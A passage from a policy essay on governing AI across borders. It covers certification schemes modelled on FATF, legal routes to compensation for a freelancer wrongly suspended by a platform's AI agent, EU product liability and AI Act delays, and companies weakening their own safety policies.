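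The proposal has to overcome several differences between AI and money laundering. Banks are a good chokepoint because nearly every large payment passes through one, and the law already requires them to know their customers. An aeroplane has to land somewhere, but an AI service can reach a customer over the internet without passing through customs. Public records of AI supply chains are also incomplete, so it would be hard to tell whether a pair of shoes was made with uncertified AI. Chips and large data centres are better chokepoints, but only for the most advanced models, so controlling them would do little about an ordinary agent that suspends accounts.

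There is also less agreement on what to check in AI than in banking. An evaluator can check whether a bank verified a customer's identity, but regulators have no comparable test for whether a developer has made its model safe, as METR's reviews show. A certification scheme could begin with simpler requirements, such as whether a country has a competent regulator, an incident office and a legal power to inspect, and add others as the science improves.

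The largest obstacle is the power of the United States and China. FATF began with the world's main financial centres, so a country that refused to cooperate had few others to turn to. The equivalent for AI would be a club that included the United States and China, but it is hard to imagine such a club refusing either of them a certificate. If they stayed out, the members could certify one another but would have to threaten the two countries whose products they most want to buy.

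### Law and large markets

These penalties and rewards still depend largely on law. The AI Act is a statute enforced through fines and courts. FATF's Recommendations are not legally binding, but banks follow them because domestic laws punish banks that don't, and EU law requires extra checks on countries on a list that mostly follows FATF's. FATF also tells countries to ratify several treaties on drugs, organised crime and terrorist financing. Insurers respond to liability law, and card networks need courts to uphold their contracts. These cases offer little evidence that norms can discipline companies without law behind them.

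But the objection doesn't show that the law has to be international. None of these penalties needed an international court to find a state in breach. Governments can pass a domestic law, and strengthen it later, without waiting for the least willing country to agree. But they can also abandon it or use it for other purposes. If the EU used the AI Act to protect European companies from foreign rivals, a foreign company could challenge this in the EU's own courts, but people in country C would have no say.

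The complaint that these penalties and rewards favour large markets is harder to answer. In 2016, FATF's evaluators gave the United States their lowest grade for its rules on revealing who really owns a company. Congress passed a law to fix this, but in 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. The United States has never been on the grey list. Turkey, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates have all spent time on it, so the list isn't limited to small countries, but no country on it has had a financial centre that others could not do without.

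In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), the legal scholar Anu Bradford argues that companies often apply EU rules worldwide because maintaining two versions of a product costs more than complying everywhere. But a platform can give workers in Europe a proper appeal and everyone else an automatic reply with just a setting based on the worker's address.

For a company that cares only about money, the most a country can take away by closing its market is the profit the company makes there. Suppose the company with €20 billion in turnover makes €25 million in profit on €100 million in revenue in country C. If C demands a check that costs €60 million, the company loses less by leaving. Meta did something similar in 2023, when it blocked news on its platforms in Canada to avoid paying publishers under a new law, and Canada is a much larger market than most.

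If ten countries of the same size ask for the same check and accept the same report, the company has €250 million in profit to lose and still pays the €60 million only once, so it would probably do the check. The ten governments don't need a treaty, but they do need to write the requirement identically and refuse separate deals when the company offers the first of them a new data centre. A small country can also ask for something cheaper, such as a copy of a report that the company already had to write for the EU. Providing the copy costs almost nothing, and country C could immediately make it a condition of doing business there.

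## Giving harmed people a route to redress across borders

A fine might persuade the platform to repair its agent, but it would not replace the freelancer's lost income. Regulators mostly try to change what a company does next, and many cannot award compensation to a victim, especially one who lives abroad. Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, reports that Brando Benifei, one of the AI Act's lead negotiators, criticizes the Act because fines can punish a company without compensating the people it harmed.

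### From finding out to getting paid

To get any redress, the freelancer needs to know that an AI system suspended her and have evidence that it made a mistake. She also needs a forum with power over the platform, and a decision that someone can enforce where the platform keeps its money.

Uber drivers in Britain and Portugal obtained some of the evidence by suing in the Netherlands, where Uber has its international headquarters. In 2023 the Amsterdam court of appeal found that Uber had closed several drivers' accounts through automated decisions and ordered the company to explain those decisions. Later that year a Dutch court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for not fully complying. The drivers relied on the GDPR, which protects people wherever they live if the company using their data is established in the EU. The GDPR also allows compensation for financial loss. If country B is in the EU,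 this is probably the freelancer's best legal claim, although she would have to show that the platform broke the GDPR, not just that its agent was wrong.

The platform's terms of service may require her to bring her claim in a forum the platform has chosen. David Heller, who delivered food for Uber in Ontario and earned a few hundred dollars a week, had accepted terms that sent disputes to arbitration in the Netherlands. Starting a case there would have cost him about US$14,500 in fees. In 2020 Canada's Supreme Court found the clause too unfair to enforce, which let him sue in Ontario. A court in country C could do the same, but not every court would.

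Suing in the company's own country has risks too. After the Bhopal disaster, Indian victims sued Union Carbide in New York, but in 1986 an American judge ruled that India was the more suitable place to hear the case. The company settled there three years later for $470 million, which was little money for each of the many thousands of victims.

If the freelancer wins in country C and the platform has no assets there, she has to ask a court in country B to enforce the judgment. Many countries enforce foreign judgments under their own law if the foreign court had a good reason to hear the case and treated both sides fairly. The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention makes enforcement more predictable between its members, which include the EU, the United Kingdom, Ukraine and Uruguay. The United States has signed but not ratified it. The convention lists the connections a case must have with the country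 where the court sat. For claims outside contract, one of the most useful of these covers only death, physical injury and damage to tangible property. The freelancer lost only money, so she would do better to sue for breach of her contract with the platform.

Courts have good reasons to refuse to enforce some foreign judgments. In 2011 a court in Ecuador ordered Chevron to pay billions of dollars for oil pollution, but the company had almost no assets in the country. In 2014 a New York judge found that the villagers' legal team had won the case through fraud and bribery. The villagers' lawyers tried to collect in Canada, Brazil and Argentina and failed. But courts' freedom to refuse also lets a company delay paying a valid judgment for years.

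Even a strong claim may not be worth bringing. If the freelancer lost $3,000 and has a 70% chance of winning, she would gain $2,100 on average, but a lawyer in country B would charge her $5,000 that she can't recover. If all 5,000 workers whom the platform wrongly suspended that year sued together, and the case cost $1 million, each would pay $200. So a country that wants small claims to reach court has to let people bring them jointly or provide a forum that costs almost nothing.

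### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU has rewritten its law on compensation for defective products to account for software. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products that companies put on the EU market or into service after 8 December 2026. The 1985 rules continue to cover products released before then. National parliaments must write the directive into their own laws and may make it stricter or weaker only where it allows.

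The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) defines software as a product. According to its recitals, which explain the rules, this includes AI systems running in the cloud, and a provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software falls outside the rules if nobody develops or supplies it commercially.

A victim has to prove that the product was defective, that it caused her damage, and that the directive covers that kind of damage, but she does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A manufacturer that designs a system able to develop unexpected behaviour is liable for any harm that behaviour causes. It can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the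 scientific knowledge of the time, although countries may remove this defence for some products. A manufacturer is also liable for defects introduced later by software updates under its control.

The rules on evidence may help victims most. If a medication app tells a diabetic to inject ten times the right dose of insulin and he spends a month in hospital, he can show the court the app's message and his medical records, which make his claim plausible. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and version records, while protecting its trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the app was defective. The court must also presume a defect if he shows that the app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. The recitals give the example of a product without the logging that the law requires.

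The manufacturer might instead disclose 40,000 pages that no ordinary patient could follow. If proving the defect is still excessively difficult for the patient, he has to show only that the app was likely to be defective, and doesn't need to explain how the AI system works. The manufacturer can no longer win just by withholding evidence, but it can challenge each of these presumptions, so the patient may still lose.

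If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the patient can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If there is neither, he can claim from a company that stores and ships the product. A distributor becomes liable if he asks it to name a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, and it fails to do so within a month. These rules work well for physical goods that pass through an EU warehouse. An app sold directly from California may have no importer or warehouse, so the patient may have no one in the EU to claim from unless another law requires the developer to appoint a representative. The AI Act does this for high-risk systems and general-purpose models.

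The directive is much less generous about what people can claim for:

| What the AI system did | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Injured someone, or caused a medically recognised psychological illness | Yes, including income lost because of the injury or illness |
| Damaged a private car | Yes |
| Deleted family photos with no backup | Yes, if there is a financial loss |
| Deleted a designer's files for a client | No, because she used them for work |
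| Rejected a job applicant because of her ethnicity | Not by itself |
| Cost a freelancer three months' income | Not by itself |

Our freelancer can't claim for her lost income under the directive because of the last row. Her loss is "pure economic loss", the legal term for money lost without any injury or damage to property, and the directive leaves it to other laws. If the suspension made her clinically depressed, she could in theory claim for the illness and for work she missed because of it, but not for work she missed because the agent had closed her account. She would also have to persuade a court that a wrongful suspension is a failure of safety.

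One reason to limit claims for purely financial loss is that a day-long cloud outage can cost a million businesses a day's sales, a risk no insurer could easily price. But many of the mistakes AI agents make will cost people only money. JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an agent their login details would bear the resulting losses themselves (ActuIA, *Agents IA*, 2026), and the directive would not change that.

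Some countries are also late in passing the national laws that the directive requires by 9 December 2026. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, whereas Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. Under general EU law, someone usually can't rely on a directive against a private company. Austrian judges would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they could, and a victim who still lost out might have to sue the Austrian state. For at least a few months, people in neighbouring countries could have different rights against the manufacturer of the same app.

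### The directive that the Commission withdrew

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help with claims outside product liability. Victims would still have had to show that a company was at fault, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a company had broken a relevant duty of care, a court could in some circumstances have presumed that the breach led to the system's harmful output. The directive could have helped victims recover losses that product liability excludes, such as those caused by discrimination, wherever national law compensated them.

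The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, and Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) argued about it again on 22 October 2026. The Socialist MEP Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, argued that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative and that its manufacturer has to pay. She wants a liability law that also covers the testing and development of AI, which would matter for cases like the break-in at Hugging Face.

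Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook and that parts of it are not yet in force. She thinks Europe can shape global rules only if it also leads in building AI, and that its developers are already falling behind American and Chinese competitors. Jozef Síkela, the commissioner who spoke in the debate, said the Commission had supported the directive, but national governments were very reluctant and no agreement was in sight. He added that the AI Act and the new product liability rules already cover some aspects of liability.

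Kokalari makes a reasonable case against more duties on developers, but it doesn't address the complaint about victims. The AI Act has no general compensation system, and the product liability rules cover only some losses. Her side could fairly reply that every new route to court raises costs for small European developers as well as for OpenAI, and nobody has shown how large those costs would be.

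The dispute doesn't follow party lines exactly. Axel Voss, a German conservative, included liability in his proposal for an international inspection system. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, names Voss among several MEPs who see gaps in the law. According to Renew Europe's *When AI chatbots harm children, who is responsible?* (2026), when the Commission withdrew the directive, it said it would assess whether a new proposal was warranted.

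The old proposal would have done little for the freelancer unless she could sue in an EU country whose law compensated her kind of loss. It would have made fault easier to prove without creating a new right to compensation.

### American cases on defective design

In the United States, families have had some success suing over how companies designed their products. Section 230, a 1996 law, generally protects platforms from lawsuits over what their users post. But a claim that a company designed its app to keep children scrolling is about the company's own choices, so it may avoid that protection.

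A Los Angeles jury accepted this kind of claim in 2026 and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to Meta's and Google's platforms as a child. Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that the jury found Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being. The judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Meta appealed in July, and ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that YouTube appealed a few days later. The verdict is encouraging for other plaintiffs, but a higher court could still reverse it.

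State governments have won much larger sums. In August, Meta agreed to pay 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories up to $17.1 billion, according to News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026). It also promised to change Instagram and Facebook, according to ABC News' *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026). The changes may protect millions of children, but the money consists of penalties owed to the states rather than compensation owed to particular children.

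Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024. She believes his conversations with its chatbots contributed to his death. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead, including those that treated the app as a defective product. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app's design was defective.

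OpenAI faces many more claims. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts 13 new complaints on 13 and 14 October alone. Eight came from state attorneys general, who mainly accuse the company of presenting harmful products as safe. Private plaintiffs filed the other five. A California court is already handling many earlier private claims together, which should reduce the cost of each. No court has yet ruled on whether the allegations in the October cases are true.

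People from other countries have begun to use these courts too. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* describes a claim by a Canadian mother in a California state court. In October the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy sued there, alleging that ChatGPT had planned how she should reduce the medication keeping her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). A claimant who sues where the company is based does not need another country to recognise the judgment. If country A is the United States, the freelancer could try suing the model's provider there, but American product liability law also generally excludes purely financial losses.

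### Complaints without a court

Several other bodies cost people little or nothing to use. They differ mainly in whether the company has to obey.

| Route | Published numbers | Must the company obey? |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Oversight Board | About 1.3 million appeals and 12 case decisions in 2022 | Yes, in the individual case |
| Dispute bodies under the Digital Services Act | More than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 | No |
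| OECD National Contact Points | More than 700 cases since 2000 | No |
| Bangladesh Accord | Two arbitrations, both of which ended in settlements | Yes |

The Oversight Board chooses a few cases that raise wider questions. It has made more than 300 non-binding recommendations, and reports that Meta has carried out or made progress on about three quarters of them. That is a good record of influencing policy, but someone who appealed in 2022 had roughly a one in 100,000 chance of a published decision. The Board did not take its first case about a permanently disabled account until January 2026, and it does not award compensation.

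Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), national regulators certify independent bodies that review platforms' decisions, including account suspensions. Users pay little or nothing, and the platform pays most of the cost. The bodies should normally decide within 90 days. The European Commission reported that they overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. People probably complain most when they have a good case, so this doesn't mean that half of all platform decisions are wrong. A platform must deal with the body in good faith but can reject its decision. It must publish how often it implements the bodies' decisions, which lets a regulator spot a platform that routinely ignores them.

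National Contact Points (NCPs) have the widest reach. Every government that follows the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies must set one up, and people anywhere can complain to it about a company based in that country. The NCP offers mediation and usually publishes a statement at the end. In 2017, mediation by the Dutch NCP led Heineken to compensate 168 former workers of its subsidiary in the Democratic Republic of Congo, who had lost their jobs during a civil war. Like the freelancer, they had lost income and lived thousands of kilometres away.

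Such results are rare. OECD Watch, a network of campaign groups, examined 250 complaints in 2015 and found that only 1% had directly improved conditions for the victims. Companies can refuse to take part. Governments could penalize those that refuse, as Canada did in 2015 when it withdrew diplomatic support from the mining company China Gold International, which had ignored a complaint about a mine in Tibet.

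### A contract that companies can't ignore

After the Rana Plaza collapse in 2013, clothing brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 brands joined, and the agreement covered about 1,600 factories. Independent engineers inspected the buildings and published their reports. Brands had to make sure their suppliers could afford the repairs, and had to stop buying from factories that refused to make them. By 2019 the factories had fixed about 90% of the problems found in the first inspections.

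The Accord was a private contract, but it let unions take a brand to binding arbitration, which they did twice in 2016 at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. Both brands settled, and one agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly for repairs. Without a settlement, the unions could have asked a court in the brand's home country to enforce the arbitrators' decision. More than 170 states have joined the 1958 New York Convention, a treaty that requires their courts to enforce foreign arbitration awards with few exceptions. The Accord therefore relied on an existing arbitration treaty for its enforcement and did not need a new treaty on factory safety.

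The accord also did much more to prevent harm than to repair it. The families of people killed at Rana Plaza received money from a separate fund of about $30 million, which depended on voluntary donations and took two years to fill. An accord for platform workers would need to give each worker a claim of her own. Platforms may have little reason to sign one, whereas the clothing brands signed after their labels were found in the rubble.

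### Local investigators and the United Nations

Victims who can't afford a lawyer may still be able to document what happened to them. *From the AI Accountability Gap to a Global Accountability Infrastructure* (Venturini and Meira, 2026) proposes a permanent international mechanism for recording harm from AI. Venturini and Meira, who work for the Latin American digital rights group Derechos Digitales, note that companies can escape scrutiny by having no legal presence in a country. They add that local journalists, unions and campaign groups often notice harm first but lack money and contact with international bodies.

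Venturini and Meira would give these groups independent funding and a shared method for recording cases, then create formal channels for sending the evidence to the UN. They would strengthen the UN's human rights bodies instead of building new ones. These bodies already examine governments' records, receive evidence and issue recommendations.

A union in country C might collect 300 wrongful suspensions this way and find that most of the messages used local slang. No single worker could have seen that pattern. The union could later use the file to support a lawsuit in country B or a complaint to an NCP.

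But UN human rights bodies can't compel companies to act. They mostly address governments, and even governments can ignore their recommendations. UN experts sometimes write to companies directly, but companies don't have to reply. A platform that has already ignored the freelancer's appeal is unlikely to pay her just because a committee in Geneva has criticised country B. The proposal would improve evidence and public attention, but she would still need a court or regulator to get compensation.

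### Where the freelancer is stopped

| Route | What stops her |
|---|---|
| Court in country C | The platform's terms may send her elsewhere, and it may have no assets in C |
| Court in country B | The case would cost more than she lost, unless other workers join it |
| GDPR claim | Country B may be outside the EU, or the platform may have followed the GDPR and still been wrong |
| EU product liability | She suffered a purely financial loss |
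| American design-defect claim | The same exclusion, and the provider may never have dealt with her |
| Oversight Board | The platform doesn't belong to Meta |
| DSA dispute body | She would have to be in the EU, and the platform could reject the decision or be too small for the rule to apply |
| National Contact Point | Country B may not have one, and the platform can refuse to take part |
| Agreement like the Accord | Nobody has signed one for her platform |
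| UN human rights bodies | They cannot order the platform to pay |

Country C could remove several of these obstacles by itself. It could refuse to enforce terms that send its workers to a foreign forum, and set up a tribunal that is cheap to use and decides claims using the platform's log and the worker's messages. It could also require any platform that recruits workers in C to appoint a local representative and keep a deposit in a local bank. A deposit of $300,000 would pay 100 workers $3,000 each, and the platform would have to top it up to keep its permission to operate. The freelancer could then bring her claim at home and be paid from the deposit, without going to a court in country B.

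The deposit has to be small enough that the platform doesn't leave, so C might start with $50,000 and raise it if claims exceed that. A platform could also ignore the requirement and keep signing up workers online. C's best response would probably be to bar local banks and payment companies from handling the platform's money, although that would also cut off the workers it still pays.

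## Keeping the rules current in a fast-moving market

Suppose country C requires platforms to test their agents on 1,000 past written messages before using them. Two years later, the freelancer's platform buys a new agent that also listens to calls. The agent passes the test, then suspends people because it misunderstands their accents. The platform has obeyed the law, but the required test no longer covers the agent's most common mistake.

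This is the pacing problem, which the American law professor Gary Marchant described in a 2011 book. Mueller and Yoo give two reasons for it. Regulators have to consult the public, study the likely effects and coordinate with other agencies. This can take years, and they may have to repeat much of it to change a rule. They also hear about new technology late, because they don't work in the companies that develop it.

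In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which reportedly matched advanced Western models with much less computing power. The bill would still have covered the largest training runs, but it would have missed a rival model of similar ability. Commentators said its threshold would have been obsolete before it took effect, which slightly overstates the problem.

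Acting early is also difficult. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was lead in petrol. As the evidence of harm grew, carmakers were already building engines that needed leaded fuel, and refineries had invested in making it.

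The freelancer's country faces the same dilemma. Before platforms used agents, nobody could have known which slang the agents would misread. By the time the evidence is available, the platforms may have dismissed the people who used to review suspensions. Collingridge advised choosing options that are easy to reverse rather than counting on better forecasts. Here that could mean making platforms keep some human reviewers until the agents have a good record.

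### How long the rules took

Johnson and Bowman (2021) argued in *A Survey of Instruments and Institutions Available for the Global Governance* that treaties take years to negotiate and that standards can create and adjust norms faster than governments can. They thought a European framework convention on AI had become unlikely, but the Council of Europe adopted one three years later. The table compares the convention with four other kinds of rule. Its last column counts the main new language models OpenAI released between the start of work on each rule and its adoption.

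| Rule | Work began | Adopted | First effect | Time to adoption | OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | January 2022 | May 2024 | April 2027 at the earliest | 28 months | 4 |
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | June 2024 | February 2025 | 38 months | 4 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | About 2020 | December 2023 | 2024 | About 3 years | At least 3 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | August 2024 | July 2025 | August 2025 | 11 months | 4 |
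| OpenAI's own safety policy, second version | December 2023 | April 2025 | April 2025 | 16 months | 4 |

The starting dates are not quite comparable. The table counts from the start of the drafting committee's mandate for the convention, the Commission's proposal for the AI Act, and the day the AI Act entered into force for the code. For OpenAI's policy, it counts from the date of the first version, because outsiders don't know when OpenAI began to revise it. The models counted are GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and o3. OpenAI did not class GPT-4.1 as a frontier model, and leaving it out would reduce each of the last two counts to three.

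The code took less than a third as long as the AI Act, but OpenAI released as many models in that time as it had while the Act was being made. So even the fastest public process in the table fell as far behind as slower ones had.

A company can revise its own policy much faster. Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles catastrophic risks, three times in 91 days. It lists four versions with effective dates from 24 February to 26 May 2026.

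### How the AI Act fell behind

The AI Act's high-risk duties, which would probably cover the platform's agent, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The harmonised standards were supposed to be ready by then. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. They missed both that deadline and an extended one of August 2025.

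A presentation published by the Council of the European Union gives several reasons for the delay. The standards were complex and the first of their kind, and reaching consensus took time. The committee had also attracted many experts who had never drafted a standard before, so wide participation, which makes standards more legitimate, contributed to the delay.

In October 2025 the two bodies tried to speed up the development of standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a small drafting group that would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the public consultation on a draft went well, the bodies would skip the formal vote and leave any remaining comments for the next version. Several key people opposed the move, according to MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters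 say* (2025).

The Commission then proposed to change the law on 19 November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It wanted to link the start of the high-risk duties to the readiness of the standards and other support, but the final text has fixed dates (A&O Shearman, 2026). Fixed dates seem wiser, because the Commission's version would have given the companies on the standards committees a reason not to hurry.

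The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and managing workers by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. It delayed the duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline for most high-risk uses.

The delay may last longer for the freelancer. If an agent is already on the market or in use before December 2027, the duties will apply only if its design changes significantly after that date. A new model inside the agent might count as a significant change, but the platform could argue that it is still the same agent.

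Digital Policy Alert records that CEN and CENELEC adopted the first standard, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, and that it gained legal effect on 14 October. The standard covers how providers of high-risk systems manage quality. By late October the other standards were still in development. EN 18286 took about 38 months from request to adoption, as long as the AI Act took from proposal to adoption.

This weakens the claim that standards are faster than law. Mueller and Yoo could reply that these standards had to fit a statute, while a private body can choose an easier subject. But ISO/IEC 42001 did not have to fit a statute and still took about three years.

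The preamble to the amendment attributes the problem both to the late standards and to the slow creation of national authorities and of the system for checking companies. Even if CEN and CENELEC had met every deadline, some countries would have had nobody ready to enforce the rules.

How quickly a text can be written or changed probably depends more on how many people must agree to it than on whether it is law. Nearly a thousand people took part in drafting the code of practice, but a small group of independent chairs wrote it and didn't need a consensus. Legislators can also move quickly when they agree. The 2026 amendment added a ban on AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, less than 13 months after the Commission proposed the amendment.

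Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the amendment's changes "more cosmetic than real". In her view, the EU postponed the duties without fixing the law. Someone who supports the duties would object instead that workers will wait at least 16 more months for protection because other people missed their deadlines.

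### Ways to revise a rule faster

A law can set a required result and let companies choose the method. A rule such as "Suspend no more than one in a thousand blameless workers a year" applies equally to an agent that reads messages and one that listens to calls. But a platform may not know what it has to do until someone writes the details, and this can lead to delays, as it did with the AI Act.

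Drafters can also put the details in a numbered annex. The law would require platforms to test their agents under the current annex, and version 3 might add calls to the messages that version 2 already covers. Platforms would have, say, six months to switch to each new version. The main drawback is confusion, since country B could be on version 3 while country C is still on version 2, and an auditor's certificate would mean something different in each.

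Somebody needs the power to change the annex. In the EU, legislators can delegate limited changes to the Commission, such as raising or lowering the 10^25 threshold for general-purpose models. The Parliament and the governments then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. This is much quicker than passing a new law, but far fewer people will notice the change. The Commission can also use delegated powers to relax rules. For example, the 2026 amendment lets it limit some duties for AI in products where other EU laws protect people at least as well.

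A review date forces regulators to reconsider a rule, and an expiry date ends the rule unless legislators renew it. Expiry dates keep obsolete rules from lingering, but useful rules can lapse too. An American law that gave companies legal protection for sharing information about cyberattacks expired in September 2025 during a budget dispute in Congress, which revived it temporarily about six weeks later. A platform that dislikes an appeals rule could also lobby against its renewal.

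Treaties can be quicker to amend if silence counts as consent. Under the 1960 version of the main treaty on ship safety, an amendment needed acceptance from two thirds of the parties, and none of the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 ever took effect. Under the 1974 version, amendments to most technical rules now take effect on a set date unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties that together have at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments used this procedure to adopt new port and ship security rules in December 2002, and the rules applied from July 2004.

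An AI treaty could use the same method for its technical annexes, although the Council of Europe's convention does not. An understaffed ministry might miss the deadline and so accept a rule that nobody there has read. A country that objects in time can stay outside the rule, but if the United States or China objected, the amendment might achieve little.

### When companies loosen their own rules

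A rule that is easier to update is also easier to weaken. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. According to Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

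Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as an attempt to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) partly supports this. It has sections on risk reports and outside review, and METR's criticism in October concerned one of those reports, so outsiders can now examine more of the company's reasoning. But the company no longer promises to stop, which leaves a forum with less to judge it by.

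The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026) describes a clause in OpenAI's policy that lets the company weaken its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model first. In the policy, OpenAI says it would acknowledge such a change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Even so, the clause makes OpenAI's safety policy depend partly on its least careful competitor.

Other companies have retreated too. In February 2025, Google removed a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms, and its announcement referred to global competition for AI leadership. Twitter, now X, left the EU's voluntary code on disinformation in 2023. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that an outside review found the leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some safety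 protocols.

Revising a policy doesn't always weaken it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company began the rewrite after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI also introduced monitoring that uses about 20% more computing. A company that had to wait three years for permission to change its policy could not have responded this way.

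Governments also weaken rules under competitive pressure, as the EU did when it delayed the AI Act. But approving the delay took eight months and votes in two institutions, so opponents had time to object in public. Anthropic, by contrast, could drop its pause commitment without anyone else's consent.

California reached a compromise in SB 53, a 2025 law that requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers may change the framework, but they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days of any material change. They can therefore revise it quickly, and critics can challenge their reasons, but the law doesn't stop a company from lowering its standards and explaining why.

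### Deciding what should be hard to change

Someone drafting a standard for platforms can sort its rules one at a time:

1. Split each rule until every part could change separately. "Test the agent fairly in every language" contains a duty to test, a list of languages, a set of cases and a passing score.
2. Ask whether a new model or product could make the part obsolete. A new agent may need different test cases, but the freelancer will still need a person to hear her appeal.
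3. Ask who would save money if the part became weaker, and whether they have a say in revising it. If the platform would save money and also sits on the committee, somebody else should have to approve any weakening.
4. Put the parts that age slowly and tempt companies to weaken them into a statute, or into a treaty if there is one. Leave the parts that age quickly and tempt nobody to a technical committee.
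5. For parts that age quickly and also tempt companies, make strengthening easy and weakening hard. A regulator could add test cases within a month, but would have to publish its reasons and wait six months before removing any.
6. Set a review date for everything, and decide in advance whether each part continues or lapses if nobody acts.

Applied to the freelancer's platform, the procedure might give this result:

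| Part of the rule | Could new technology make it obsolete? | Would the platform gain from weakening it? | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasons and a human appeal | Hardly | Yes | Parliament |
| Ten-day limit for appeals | Hardly | Yes | The regulator may shorten it, but only parliament may lengthen it |
| Test cases and languages | Yes | Yes | The regulator, quickly to add and slowly to remove |
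| File format of the decision log | Yes | Hardly | A technical committee |

Most AI safety rules probably belong with the test cases, because they need frequent revision and the companies that know enough to revise them also pay to comply with them. That makes the fifth step the most important and the easiest to get wrong. A change can be stricter in one way and weaker in another. For example, a new test might add calls but drop half of the written messages. The regulator should treat such a change as a weakening until someone shows otherwise.

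Country C may not have the staff to revise an annex itself. It could adopt an international standard and provide that each new version becomes law after 90 days unless its regulator objects. One competent official could compare the old and new versions and mark every requirement that was dropped. The regulator could then accept the new test for calls and keep the old one for messages.

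## Identifying what only agreement between states can secure

Country C's regulator can keep its platform rules up to date, but it cannot inspect another country's army or recall an AI model that thousands of people have downloaded. Cases like these are the best test of whether a regime needs a treaty, because domestic law, audits and market pressure are weakest there.

### Governments as users of AI

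Both the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention exempt governments' use of AI for national security from their usual rules. Other kinds of pressure fail here too. Suppose country B's intelligence service uses an AI agent to choose which foreign freelancers to spy on. The service has no customers to lose, needs no insurer, and keeps its logs secret. Judges and members of parliament in country B may be able to question the service, but mostly on behalf of their own citizens.

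Foreign pressure has occasionally worked. In 2020 the EU's highest court struck down an arrangement that thousands of companies used to send personal data to the United States, partly because Europeans had no proper way to challenge American surveillance. In 2022 President Biden issued an executive order creating a court to review their complaints. The court can order an intelligence agency to delete data, but it never tells people whether an agency spied on them, and a later president could revoke the order. The threat to trade still changed how a government treats foreigners it may have spied on, but Country C has no comparable threat to make.

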